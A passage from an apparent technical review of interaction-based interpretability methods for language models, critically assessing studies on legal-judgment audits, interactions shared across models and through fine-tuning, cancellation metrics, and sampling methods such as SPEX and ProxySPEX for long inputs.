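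Most of these comparisons look for changes that shouldn't happen. A model that gave the same judgment every time would show none, so tests should also check that answers change when they should. Posner and Saran did this by varying the precedent. *PROSE* (2026) uses pairs of guilty and innocent versions of a case to study a bias towards guilt. Its instructions for writing the innocent version require changing only one element of the offence and keeping the other material facts as far as possible. They also rule out shortcuts to innocence such as self-defence. For Andy and Bob, this would mean removing Andy's attack while leaving Bob's in place. If a model still answered "assault" for Andy, that would be much stronger evidence of confusion than an effect of 0.93 on a mostly masked prompt.

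Interactions take more computation than these tests and require access to the model's embeddings. They also depend on masked text, whereas changing a fact leaves a story that someone might write.

With interactions, nobody has to know in advance which facts to change. Hu and colleagues had legal experts draw up their list of factors, and probably no one would have thought of "a day's work". Interactions can also reveal influences that offset each other. If a researcher removed Bob's attack from the story, the effects of the shovel and the death might cancel, and the attack would seem to have no effect on SaulLM's output. The separate effects suggest a more revealing change, in which Bob still hits Charlie with the shovel but Charlie survives. SaulLM's confidence that Andy committed assault should then rise, even though Andy's actions are unchanged.

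## Do different models share interactions, and do these survive fine-tuning?

Unlike the legal audit, comparing models doesn't require experts to label phrases. If the same interaction appears in models from different developers, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Zhang's group published two studies in mid-2026 that therefore treat sharing as a sign that an interaction is reliable. One compares finished models, and the other follows models through further training.

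### Sixteen models, forty prompts

Lou and colleagues compared 16 models with public weights and at most 15 billion parameters each: six Qwen models, three LLaMA models, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, Falcon-7B, GLM-Z1-9B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. The prompts were the beginnings of 20 sentences from a collection of financial texts and 20 from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. To save computation, they compared only selected pairs of models.

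To give both models in a pair the same target token, Lou and colleagues ranked all possible next tokens by each model's score, added the two ranks, and chose the token with the lowest sum. They then extracted the interactions among ten words separately for each model. In one example, "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to a model's score for "variation".

Two models share an interaction if both have a salient effect of the same type (AND or OR) and the same sign for the same set of words. The sizes can differ, so effects of +0.1 in one model and +2 in the other would count as shared if both were salient.

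For each prediction, 2 to 22 interactions were shared and 58 to 78 were not. The shared ones were stronger on average, involved fewer words and were mostly positive. To measure how much they contribute to the score, Lou and colleagues compute

κ = |total of shared effects| / (|total of shared effects| + |total of non-shared effects|).

They average this over the prompts and over the two models in the pair. Between relatively advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and LLaMA3-8B, κ ranged from 60.99% to 77.46% on the financial texts. Lou and colleagues describe this as more than two-thirds of the score, but the lower end of the range is below two-thirds. BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B shared less with other models. The pattern on WikiText was similar.

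Positive and negative effects offset each other in the totals used to compute κ. Suppose the shared effects add up to +3, and the non-shared effects are +5 and −4. Then κ is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, even though the shared effects have only a quarter of the total strength. A high κ can therefore mean either that two models work mostly alike or that their differences happen to cancel on the full prompt.

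### Two formulas for cancellation

The two 2026 studies measure cancellation with the same ratio:

ρ = |sum of all effects| / sum of all strengths.

If ρ is 100%, all effects point the same way. If it is 0, they cancel completely. Chen and colleagues instead add up the AND and OR effects separately in the legal study and subtract the result from 1:

cancellation = 1 − (|sum of AND effects| + |sum of OR effects|) / sum of all strengths.

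These are the legal study's results, in percent:

| Model | LexGLUE | LegalBench | CAIL2018 | LeCaRD | LEVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 29.97 | 76.60 | – | – | – |
| BAI-Law | – | – | 62.67 | 85.38 | 83.72 |
| Qwen | 98.25 | 75.31 | 78.00 | 78.70 | 78.40 |
| DeepSeek | 96.18 | 83.10 | 82.46 | 65.58 | 77.58 |

Chen and colleagues interpret high cancellation as a sign of ambiguity in a model's judgment and say that more reliable large models typically have less cancellation. The table doesn't support this well. SaulLM, the smallest of the four models, has by far the lowest value, on a dataset where the two 14-billion-parameter models have the highest. Chen and colleagues don't explain this difference.

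The amount of cancellation depends on how the program splits the scores, even when the model and its scores stay the same. For the report in which "robbed" and "stole" are interchangeable, the AND explanation has effects of 2, 2 and −2. They add up to 2 and have a total strength of 6, so cancellation is 1 − 2/6, or 67%. The OR explanation has a single effect of 2 and no cancellation.

The ratio ρ is less affected by this problem than the legal formula is. All interactions are active on the full prompt, so universal matching makes their effects add up to the full prompt's score minus the score with every chosen phrase masked. The split changes the total strength of the interactions but not this sum. The program minimizes total strength, so it chooses an explanation with the least cancellation. Explanations that tie for the lowest strength have the same ρ. This holds when ρ covers all interactions,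 but not when it covers only the shared or only the non-shared ones.

The legal formula can give different results for equivalent explanations. The program can list a single phrase's effect under either AND or OR without changing its meaning, because the phrase is either present or absent. In SaulLM, "with a shovel" has an effect of +0.93 and "death" has one of −1.04. If these were the only effects and both were listed under AND, cancellation would be 94%. If the program moved "death" to the OR list, cancellation would be zero. SaulLM's 29.97% might result from how the program listed such effects, or the phrases might support its answers more consistently.

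Cancellation isn't necessarily noise, either. In the film review, the effects of "not" (−0.2), "bad" (−2) and the pair (+3.2) add up to 1 and have a total strength of 5.4, so 81% of the strength cancels. Allowing OR interactions lowers this only to 80%. But the model handles the negation correctly, and it could hardly do so without one effect reversing another.

Shared and non-shared interactions are also hard to compare on ρ because the two groups differ in size. If ten effects of equal strength have random signs, ρ averages about 25%. For seventy such effects it averages about 10%, because positive and negative effects cancel more completely in larger groups. The small number of shared interactions could therefore explain part of their higher ρ. It probably does not explain all of it, since most shared effects are positive, but Lou and colleagues could check by computing ρ for random groups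 of non-shared interactions of the same size as the shared group.

### How much sharing would chance produce?

If each model's list has 80 of the 2,046 possible interactions, two random lists would share about three, and one or two of those would have matching signs. The lowest count, two, is therefore no better than chance, while 22 is far above it.

However, strong effects often have low order, and there are few low-order combinations, so real lists overlap more by chance than random selections from all combinations would. With ten words, two models that each have five strong single-word AND effects would share 2.5 of them on average by chance. If each has five strong five-word effects, they would share only 0.1 on average, because there are 252 five-word combinations. Shared interactions would therefore tend to be simpler than non-shared ones even if the two models were unrelated. High-order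 effects also magnify small fluctuations in the scores, which makes them less likely to match.

For a fairer comparison, a researcher could randomly swap the ten words in one model's list and count the matches again. This would keep the orders but remove the connection between the words. Repeating it many times would show how much sharing to expect from the orders alone, without any new model runs.

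The choice of target token also makes agreement between the models more likely. Both models tend to rank the token highly, so the words of the prompt usually raise its score in both, and strong effects are more likely to be positive in both. This choice is reasonable for studying how models reach the same prediction, but it leaves out cases where their predictions differ.

Some of the difference between advanced and weaker models may have other causes. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are much smaller than the rest, and they learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas the other models learned to continue a text. They might share few interactions because of this difference in task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is a LLaMA model with further training, so its similarity to LLaMA3-8B is not evidence that independent models converge. The high κ values between the Qwen, LLaMA,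 Gemma and GLM families are better evidence. Lou and colleagues could strengthen their claim about advanced models by correlating κ with benchmark scores across all pairs.

### Extracting interactions from two models together

Before comparing interactions across models, it helps to know whether repeated analyses of the same model find the same ones. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* tests this on two sizes of BERT trained to judge sentiment. It analyses each model twice, starting from different random values of γ, and compares the 100 strongest interactions of each type.

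| Model | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

With ten words, two random lists of 100 interactions would overlap by about 10%, so some of these results are hardly better than chance. The paper suggests that the program ended up in different local minima, but the total strength is a convex function of γ, so it is more likely that many different explanations tie for the minimum or that the program stopped before reaching it. Lists of 100 also include many weak effects, which are probably less stable than the strongest ones, but for one sentence shown in the paper, even the top five differed.

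Lou and colleagues analysed each model separately and report no comparison between repeated runs on the same model. If repeated runs would also have shared only a few interactions, many of the 58 to 78 non-shared interactions may differ because of the program rather than the models, and the true similarity could be higher than reported. Starting every run from the same values of γ would make the lists more repeatable, but the choice between tied explanations would be just as arbitrary.

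The 2024 paper's solution is to extract the interactions of several models together. The program minimises a total that includes, for each set of words, only the largest strength in any model. If "not bad" has an effect of 3 in one model, a second model can have an effect of up to 3 for the same pair without increasing this total. A smaller penalty on all strengths keeps the program from adding redundant interactions. The models also share part of γ, and the program limits how far each model's γ can differ from the shared part.

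For one sentence, the method raised the number of top-50 interactions shared by BERT-base and BERT-large from 16 to 25. Across all sentences, the explanations became slightly less sparse. When several explanations fit a model equally well, it makes sense to choose one that also fits another model. But because the method favors shared interactions, it will find more of them, so the count of 25 doesn't measure how similar the models are. Applying the method to a trained model and one with random weights would show how much agreement it can create.

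The paper also found that interactions were more similar between larger language models, such as LLaMA and Aquila-7B, than between the two BERT models. It suggests that small models are less able to discard wrongly learned interactions. This anticipates the main claim of Lou and colleagues, who drop the joint extraction to avoid its built-in bias toward agreement.

### What fine-tuning removes and adds

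Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why supervised fine-tuning helps some language models and harms others. They fine-tuned models in seven runs:

| Dataset | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | legal questions and answers | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k | more than 15,000 instructions with responses | Gemma-3-4B |

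All of them were versions that their developers had already trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Each run went through its dataset 30 times, with 64 examples per training step. At various steps, they extracted the interactions behind the first token of the response and sorted them into three groups:

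- Removed interactions were salient before fine-tuning but are not salient now.
- Preserved interactions have been salient at every check since the start.
- Newly emerged interactions are salient now but are not preserved.

Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mainly high-order. Their positive and negative effects almost completely cancelled out, and hardly any of them also appeared in a second model. The preserved interactions were few and mainly low-order. In most cases, more than half of their strength came from interactions that the second model shared. The set of preserved interactions hardly changed after the first 1,000 steps, but those interactions kept getting stronger.

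Few new interactions emerged in the early phase, and these resembled the preserved ones. Later, many more appeared, mostly of high order, with strong cancellation and little sharing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning briefly removes noise and then causes overfitting. They say that the later interactions correlate strongly with a growing gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on test examples, but they give no coefficient. (The loss measures how little probability the model gives to the correct tokens.)

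The sorting depends on a threshold, so an effect that weakens from just above it to just below it counts as removed. If the effect later recovers, it counts as newly emerged, although the model had it from the start. Weak, high-order effects are especially likely to drift across the threshold. Strong effects are more likely to stay above it at every check, so the preserved group looks better partly because of selection.

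Random variation in the extraction can't explain all the results, because the preserved group became stable. An interaction stays in that group only if it appears on every list, so the group would soon be empty if each check produced an almost unrelated list. The program must therefore find at least some interactions consistently within a run. Repeating the extraction on an unchanged model would show how many "removed" and "new" interactions to expect without any training.

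The comparison with a second model also has limitations. On GoEmotions, the second model was a fine-tuned Llama-2, or a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B when Llama-2 was the subject. An interaction that both models originally had but lost in fine-tuning would therefore count as not shared, which could help explain why the removed interactions scored close to zero. On the legal data, the two Qwen models were compared with each other, so their agreement may reflect their common origin. Gemma had no comparison model.

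In their graphs of sharing and ρ, Zhang and colleagues start the curves for new interactions at 100% and those for removed interactions at 0, because there are no new or removed interactions before fine-tuning. An initial fall from 100% is therefore not a measured decline.

### Is the preserved group enough for a prediction?

Zhang and colleagues call the preserved interactions the "backbone" of the model's predictions. In support, they report that these interactions cancel each other out less, contribute more on average, and predict the target token better when used alone. To test the last point, they add up the effects in one group, treat the sum as log-odds, convert it into a probability and calculate the loss on test examples.

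These three checks are not fully independent, because they all use the sum of a group's effects after cancellation. A group that cancels completely has a sum of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. Any group with a positive sum gives the target token a higher probability and a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues had already found that the removed interactions cancel, so those interactions were bound to do worse on this test.

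The calculation also leaves out the starting level, which is the score with all chosen words masked. If the starting level is −4 and the preserved effects add up to +3, the effects alone give the token a probability of 95%, but including the starting level lowers it to 27%. A better test would start from the complete explanation, leave out one group of effects at a time, and measure how much worse the rest predicts the model's scores on masked prompts.

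### Does this tell developers when to stop?

Zhang and colleagues propose using interactions to decide when to end fine-tuning, before the model starts to overfit, but they report no test of this. Testing it would mean stopping some runs based on their interactions and others when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise, then comparing the resulting models on new examples. Measuring held-out loss takes one model run per example, whereas computing interactions takes 1,024 runs per prompt, so interactions would have to detect overfitting earlier or more reliably to justify the extra computation.

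*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) independently supports stopping early. It argues that a pretrained model usually starts fairly close to its target and that errors accumulate as training continues. In this theory, both favour a small number of passes through the data. But the optimal stopping time can't be calculated directly in practice, so the theory doesn't provide a rule to compare with the one based on interactions.

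The early phase is also longer than it sounds. It lasts a thousand steps of 64 examples, or 64,000 in total, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a small number of training samples. That is more than one pass through GoEmotions and about four through Dolly, so a developer who makes only a few passes might finish before the phase ends or shortly after. Overfitting during the rest of a 30-pass run is not surprising.

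The timing may also depend on the training schedule. Zhang and colleagues gradually raised the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, over the first tenth of each run. A full run on GoEmotions has around 27,000 steps if it uses all the comments, so the learning rate would still be rising at step 1,000. A shorter run would reach its highest learning rate sooner, so its early phase might also end sooner.

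They also suggest that collecting large fine-tuning datasets may have limited value. Their experiments can't establish this, because seeing the same 15,000 examples 30 times encourages a model to memorise them, while seeing 450,000 different examples may teach it something. To separate these effects, they could train on datasets of different sizes for the same number of steps.

### From shared to reliable

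An interaction that appears in only one model may be an accident of that model's training. An interaction found in two models can still be unsound, because models can learn the same mistake from similar text. In both legal models, for example, "death" lowers the score of the correct judgment on Andy, although Bob caused the death. The models were given the case in different languages and produced different answers, so this isn't strictly a shared interaction, but people might mistake such agreement for reliability.

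Low order and consistent direction don't guarantee soundness either. For example, the effect of Bob's shovel on SaulLM's judgment of Andy looks like a good interaction by the standards of the two 2026 studies, because it involves a single phrase and supports the model's answer.

Studies of models' answers show that different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

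Models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. The correlation was just as high after the researchers excluded questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

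*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Its main measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so the accurate models' greater number of correct answers doesn't inflate the result. The greater similarity that Lou and colleagues found among advanced models could therefore include shared errors as well as shared knowledge.

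None of these three studies examined interactions, and two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Lou and colleagues could look for shared errors in their own data, because they chose target tokens that the models favoured, even when these differed from the original next word. If κ is as high for factually wrong predictions as for right ones, shared interactions indicate that models agree, not that they are reliable. This test would work best on sentences with only one correct continuation, because in other sentences a word that differs from the original is often still reasonable.

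The legal study would allow a more direct test because its phrases are already labeled. For cases where Qwen and DeepSeek gave the same answer, Chen and colleagues could calculate the reliable ratio separately for shared and non-shared interactions. They would have to compare interactions of the same order, because the order affects the ratio that chance would produce. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model with further training, so adding a third model from another family would make the result more convincing.

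## Can the methods handle long inputs?

Extracting interactions exactly takes 2^n model runs for n phrases. At 50 runs a second, ten phrases (1,024 runs) would take about 20 seconds, twenty (about a million runs) about six hours, and thirty about eight months. A 1,000-word case with every word as its own phrase would need about 10^301 runs, which no computer could manage. Long prompts also make each run slower, and the arithmetic on the scores grows at the same rate as the number of runs.

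Researchers can restrict the analysis to a few phrases, as Zhang's group does. Or they can score a small sample of the masked prompts and infer the strong interactions from those scores, an approach that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed since 2024.

### Keeping the number of phrases small

Chen and colleagues consider 10 to 12 phrases enough for most analyses. Zhang and colleagues write that fewer than ten important text segments often suffice, though they give no figures. An exact fit doesn't show that the chosen phrases are enough, because any choice of phrases gives one. A simple check would be to mask all the facts except the ten chosen phrases. If the score stays close to that of the full prompt, the phrases are probably enough.

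Using sentences or paragraphs as units lets ten units cover a longer text, but it hides what happens inside each unit, because a unit's effect is the sum of all the effects within it. If "not bad" is one unit, its effect is +1, and the reversal of −2 by +3.2 is hidden. Similarly, in the case of Andy and Bob, the single-phrase effects of Bob's acts on SaulLM's score nearly cancel, so the whole sentence about Bob might look almost harmless if it were one unit. Larger units also have the advantage that a document with a missing sentence reads more naturally than a sentence with missing words.

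Leaving the rest of the text unmasked also saves runs, but the unmasked part grows with the document. A researcher who picks ten words out of 1,000 to analyze leaves the other 990 in place. Suppose a contract states a deadline twice and the researcher chooses only one mention. Masking that mention changes the output little, because the model can still read the other one, so the deadline looks unimportant. The OR interaction between the two mentions can appear only if the researcher chooses both.

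Chen and colleagues suggest choosing which phrases to keep by first running an attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients or LIME. Integrated Gradients measures how sensitive the score is to each word as the input changes gradually from a baseline to the real text. LIME approximates the scores on masked prompts by giving each word a fixed number of points. This selection step takes little compute, but it can discard phrases that matter in combination. Suppose two phrases each lower the score by 1 when they appear alone and leave it unchanged when they appear together. The pair has an effect of +2, the strongest in the explanation. But each phrase lowers the score by 1 when the other is absent and raises it by 1 when the other is present, so its Shapley value is zero. A selection based on Shapley values would drop both. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but in a long document partial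 cancellation is enough to keep a phrase out of the top ten.

### Recovering AND effects from a sample

If only a few hundred interactions have any effect, a few thousand scores might contain enough information to identify them. But it is hard to find those few hundred among the huge number of possible combinations.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, borrow a solution from medicine. In 1943, Robert Dorfman pointed out that an army could find soldiers with syphilis using fewer tests if it pooled many blood samples and tested the mixture. Their method, the sparse Möbius transform, pools words in a similar way. It treats the whole score as the AND part and works as follows:

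1. Assign the words to a few groups, which may overlap. Switch the groups on and off in every combination, and mask a word whenever any of its groups is off. Eight groups give 256 masked prompts.
2. Apply the AND formula to the groups instead of the words. The result for a set of groups is the total effect of all word interactions that involve every group in the set and no other group.
3. Repeat the runs with some extra words masked. If a total drops to zero, its interactions all contain at least one of the extra words. If it doesn't change, they contain none of them. When every such test gives one of these two results, the total comes from a single interaction, and the tests reveal its words. A partial change means that several interactions are mixed together.
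4. Regroup the words, repeat the process, and subtract the interactions already found. A total that mixed two interactions may now contain only one, which the program can identify.

With K non-zero interactions among n words, the number of runs grows in proportion to K × n. If no interaction has more than t words, pooling the extra words in step 3 reduces this to K × t × log n. The method saves little on short texts. For "Her acting never fails to impress", it takes 56 runs to recover four interactions, while scoring every masked version takes 64. It saves more on longer inputs. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 interactions, about 100,000 scores were enough to recover every interaction exactly.

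The guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The basic version assumes that the interacting sets are chosen at random from all possible sets, so a typical interaction in a 1,000-word text would involve about 500 words, far more than the two in "not bad". The version that limits each interaction to t words is much closer to language, but it still assumes that interactions are scattered at random. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions are probably correlated, since words that interact in pairs are likely to appear together in larger interactions too.

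They tested real models only with around 20 inputs, few enough to compute every effect for comparison. The models were a sentiment classifier and a model that answers multiple-choice questions, both built on the language model BERT, and a program for diagnosing breast cancer. In all three cases, a few thousand AND effects out of about a million reproduced the scores almost perfectly. This is useful evidence for sparsity from outside Zhang's group. But a few thousand effects are too many to read, and far more than the 50 to 150 that Zhang's group reports for ten words.

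In their next paper, the Berkeley researchers wrote that the sparse Möbius transform fails in practice because the AND formula amplifies noise. Real models also have a vast number of weak, nonzero interactions, and each total in step 2 includes many of them. Zhang and colleagues still list the transform among the ways to reduce the computation their own method needs, without mentioning this problem.

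### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, replaced the AND effects with Fourier coefficients, which are less sensitive to noise. The coefficient of a set of words S is

F(S) = the average of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(T) over all masked prompts T,

where |S ∩ T| is the number of words from S that are visible in T. The sign is positive when this number is even and negative when it is odd. For "not" and "bad", the score averages 0.5 when both words or neither are visible (+1 and 0) and −1.1 when exactly one is (−0.2 and −2). The coefficient of the pair is half the difference, or 0.8. Because each coefficient is an average over all masked prompts, random fluctuations tend to cancel instead of accumulating.

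The method assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that most of these involve at most about five words. The program randomly assigns each word to some of eight groups and again tries all 256 ways of switching the groups on and off. This time, a word is visible when an odd number of its groups are on. As before, each result is a total over many word combinations, and the aim is to find totals that one strong combination dominates.

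To identify the words in that combination, the program reverses the state of certain words in all 256 prompts, masking those that were visible and restoring those that were masked. A Fourier coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the reversed words, and otherwise stays the same. Repeating this with different selections of reversed words produces a sequence of plus and minus signs that identifies the combination.

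Some signs will be wrong because weaker combinations interfere. The program therefore uses a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, to choose which words to reverse. The basic decoder can handle a combined total of at most five words and wrong signs, so it tolerates two wrong signs for a three-word combination but none for a five-word one. A refined version that accounts for how clear each sign is can sometimes correct more.

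For a text of 1,000 words, the program uses three random groupings with 256 settings each, and runs each setting once without reversals and 55 times with them. That makes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. The number of runs rises very slowly with length. The masks are all known in advance, so many computers can share the work. For inputs of up to 14 phrases, scoring every masked prompt takes less computation.

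Kang and colleagues used R² to measure how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's scores on 10,000 random masked versions of each text. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. This is a stricter test than matching the scores that a program used to derive the effects. The texts were film reviews, scored by a version of DistilBERT, and questions from DROP and HotpotQA, given to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

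| Task and unit | Units per text | SPEX | Best method without interactions | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, words | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
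| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

The methods without interactions are LIME and a fit based on Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but give every masked prompt equal weight. The interaction indices are Faith-Shap, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Banzhaf, a variant of Faith-Shap that also weights all masked prompts equally. A dash means these indices would have taken too long to compute, because they consider every combination up to a chosen order. Shapley values themselves did far worse, with an R² as low as −17 on the longest reviews, but the test isn't fair to them because they are meant to divide up the score of the full prompt, not to predict the scores of masked ones.

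SPEX beats the simpler methods in every row of the table, but its advantage shrinks on long passages. On DROP passages of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX leaves 45% of the variation in scores unexplained, compared with 52% for the best method without interactions.

The results for the longest reviews are weaker evidence than they appear, because DistilBERT normally reads at most 512 tokens. Unless Kang and colleagues extended this limit, most of a 1,500-word review never reached the model and couldn't affect the score. The best evidence on long inputs therefore comes from the DROP passages and the HotpotQA articles. At a typical 20 words per sentence, 127 sentences come to about 2,500 words.

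The number of coefficients that SPEX found also fell with length, from an average of 370 in the shortest reviews to 82 in the longest. Kang and colleagues take the low numbers as a sign of sparsity. But R² fell too, so the numbers are probably low partly because SPEX missed many weak interactions in the longer texts.

A bigger concern is that random masks remove about half of the text. With a 1,000-word input, between 450 and 550 words almost always remain visible. A high R² therefore shows that the explanation predicts how the model scores documents with about half their words missing, which may differ a lot from how it scores the complete document. This matters less with ten phrases, because the exact method includes the full prompt and every version missing only one or two phrases.

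Kang and colleagues ran one test that starts from the complete text. They used each explanation to choose the words or sentences whose removal should change the output most, removed them, and measured the change. For long texts, removing SPEX's choices changed the output more than removing those of the methods without interactions. This suggests that the coefficients reflect something about the full text as well, though the test measures how well a method finds influential words and doesn't check each interaction.

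### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reduced the number of runs by also assuming that large combinations are usually built on smaller ones. The researchers checked this assumption on 20 film reviews and 20 image captions. They listed the combinations with the strongest Fourier coefficients that SPEX found, removed one word at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller combination was also on the list. On average, it was more than 80% of the time.

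Part of this hierarchy follows from the mathematics. A single AND interaction among three words produces Fourier coefficients of equal strength for all eight subsets of those words, including the empty one, so the smaller combinations appear in the list even if the model responds only to all three words together. The finding still justifies the shortcut, but it doesn't show that models build large AND interactions out of smaller ones.

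ProxySPEX masks each word at random with probability 1/2, instead of using special masks. It then trains gradient boosted trees to predict the language model's scores from the masks. A decision tree checks a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether "never" is visible and then whether "fails" is, and gives a score at the end of each path. Boosting adds many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Running these trees takes almost no compute, so they serve as a stand-in for the language model.

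Another program converts the trees into Fourier coefficients exactly. Wherever a tree splits on a word, the program assigns the average of the two branches' coefficients to combinations without that word, and half their difference to combinations with it. It works from the leaves of each tree up to the root, then adds the results across all the trees to get the full list of coefficients. About 200 of the strongest coefficients predicted scores as well as the full list.

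Butler and colleagues used between 2 × n × log₂ n and 8 × n × log₂ n runs for a text with n units. The table compares this with the main setting of SPEX. ProxySPEX's figures for 1,000 units are an extrapolation, because the longest texts in its tests had 512 words.

| Units | Every masked prompt | SPEX | ProxySPEX, smallest budget | ProxySPEX, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 21,504 | 173 | 691 |
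| 100 | about 10^30 | 31,488 | 1,329 | 5,315 |
| 500 | about 10^150 | 39,168 | 8,966 | 35,863 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 43,008 | 19,932 | 79,726 |

In the reported experiments, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs on film reviews and image captions. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captions, partly because training its trees takes time. Across all four tasks, which also included DROP and HotpotQA, its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of Lasso, which here gives each unit a fixed score and ignores interactions. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after Lasso had stopped. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX was often no better than Lasso.

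ProxySPEX can miss a strong combination when its smaller parts have no Fourier coefficients of their own. Boosted trees add one question at a time, and each question has to improve the predictions. For the two phrases that lower the score separately but not together, knowing about only one doesn't improve the prediction, so there is no reason to add a question about either. Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem on artificial functions made of ten random five-word combinations, on which the trees performed poorly. SPEX doesn't depend on the smaller combinations, so it would be the safer choice when a researcher suspects hidden pairs like this and has enough compute for the runs.

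### From Fourier coefficients to AND and OR effects

Fourier coefficients are harder to interpret than AND effects, because few people think about whether the number of visible words is odd or even. Fortunately, there is a simple conversion. If the whole score is the AND part, the AND effect of a set S is

A(S) = (−2)^|S| · the sum of F(T) over all sets T that contain S.

Butler and colleagues also derived the formula for OR effects when the whole score is the OR part:

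O(S) = −(−2)^|S| · the sum of (−1)^|T| · F(T) over all sets T that contain S.

For the film review, the formulas give these values:

| Set | Fourier coefficient | AND effect | OR effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.7 | −0.2 | +3.0 |
| "bad" | +0.2 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| "not" and "bad" | +0.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 |

The AND and OR columns are two separate explanations, each of which reproduces all the scores. Zhang's group divides the score between AND and OR parts to find the simplest mixture, but SPEX and ProxySPEX do not. For the report in which "robbed" and "stole" are interchangeable, Fourier analysis produces three coefficients of −0.5, one for each word and one for the pair. The OR formula turns them into the single OR effect of 2, but the AND formula gives three effects of 2, 2 and −2. With a real document, a researcher would have both lists and no rule for combining them.

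The conversion also brings back the noise problem. A five-word AND effect is a sum of Fourier coefficients multiplied by 32, so an error of 0.01 in one coefficient becomes an error of 0.32 in the AND effect. A five-word AND interaction with an effect of 3.2 is also spread over 32 Fourier coefficients of 0.1 each, which the program could easily miss. The method is therefore best at finding interactions among a few words, and if it finds no interactions among many words, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

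Combining the two approaches would avoid some of these problems. For a judgment of 50 sentences, a researcher could first run ProxySPEX on the sentences with its largest budget (about 2,300 runs) to find which ones matter, including those that matter only in combination with others. The researcher could then pick ten phrases from these sentences, leave the rest of the judgment visible, and extract exact AND and OR interactions with another 1,024 runs. The total is a little over three times the number of runs for one case in the legal audit. This approach would still miss interactions with the phrases left out, but the researcher would no longer choose phrases by how important each looks by itself.

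### What access is needed

Embedding masks require the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. The Berkeley methods replace words in the text with a placeholder for an unknown word, which works with any model that returns scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX as highly transferable for this reason, but adds that its tests cover only a handful of datasets. The step-by-step extraction of AND and OR interactions would also work with such placeholders, since it needs only a score for each masked prompt. The results could differ from those with embedding masks, because a model may treat the placeholder as part of the text.

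Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a closed model, using a puzzle of about 50 words that ends with a true-or-false question. Their output score was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". A similar margin between two answers could explain why SaulLM switched from "robbery" to "not mentioned".

Longer answers are harder to score without direct access to the model. Many interfaces return probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and a few alternatives. When most of the facts in a case are masked, "assault" may not be among those tokens. For an answer of several tokens, such as "intentional injury", the interface also has to calculate the probability of text the user supplies, and not all interfaces do this.

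If an interface returns only text, a researcher can send each masked prompt many times and count how often the target answer appears. With 100 repetitions, the estimate of a 50% probability has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Analyzing the ten phrases of one legal case this way takes 102,400 requests, and a 50-word text in SPEX's main setting would take about 2.8 million.

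## Do multi-step answers break down into stable interactions?

Chen and colleagues extend their finding about low-order interactions to models that write out a chain of thought. They believe the apparent long chains of reasoning are guesses from a few local words, much like those of a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

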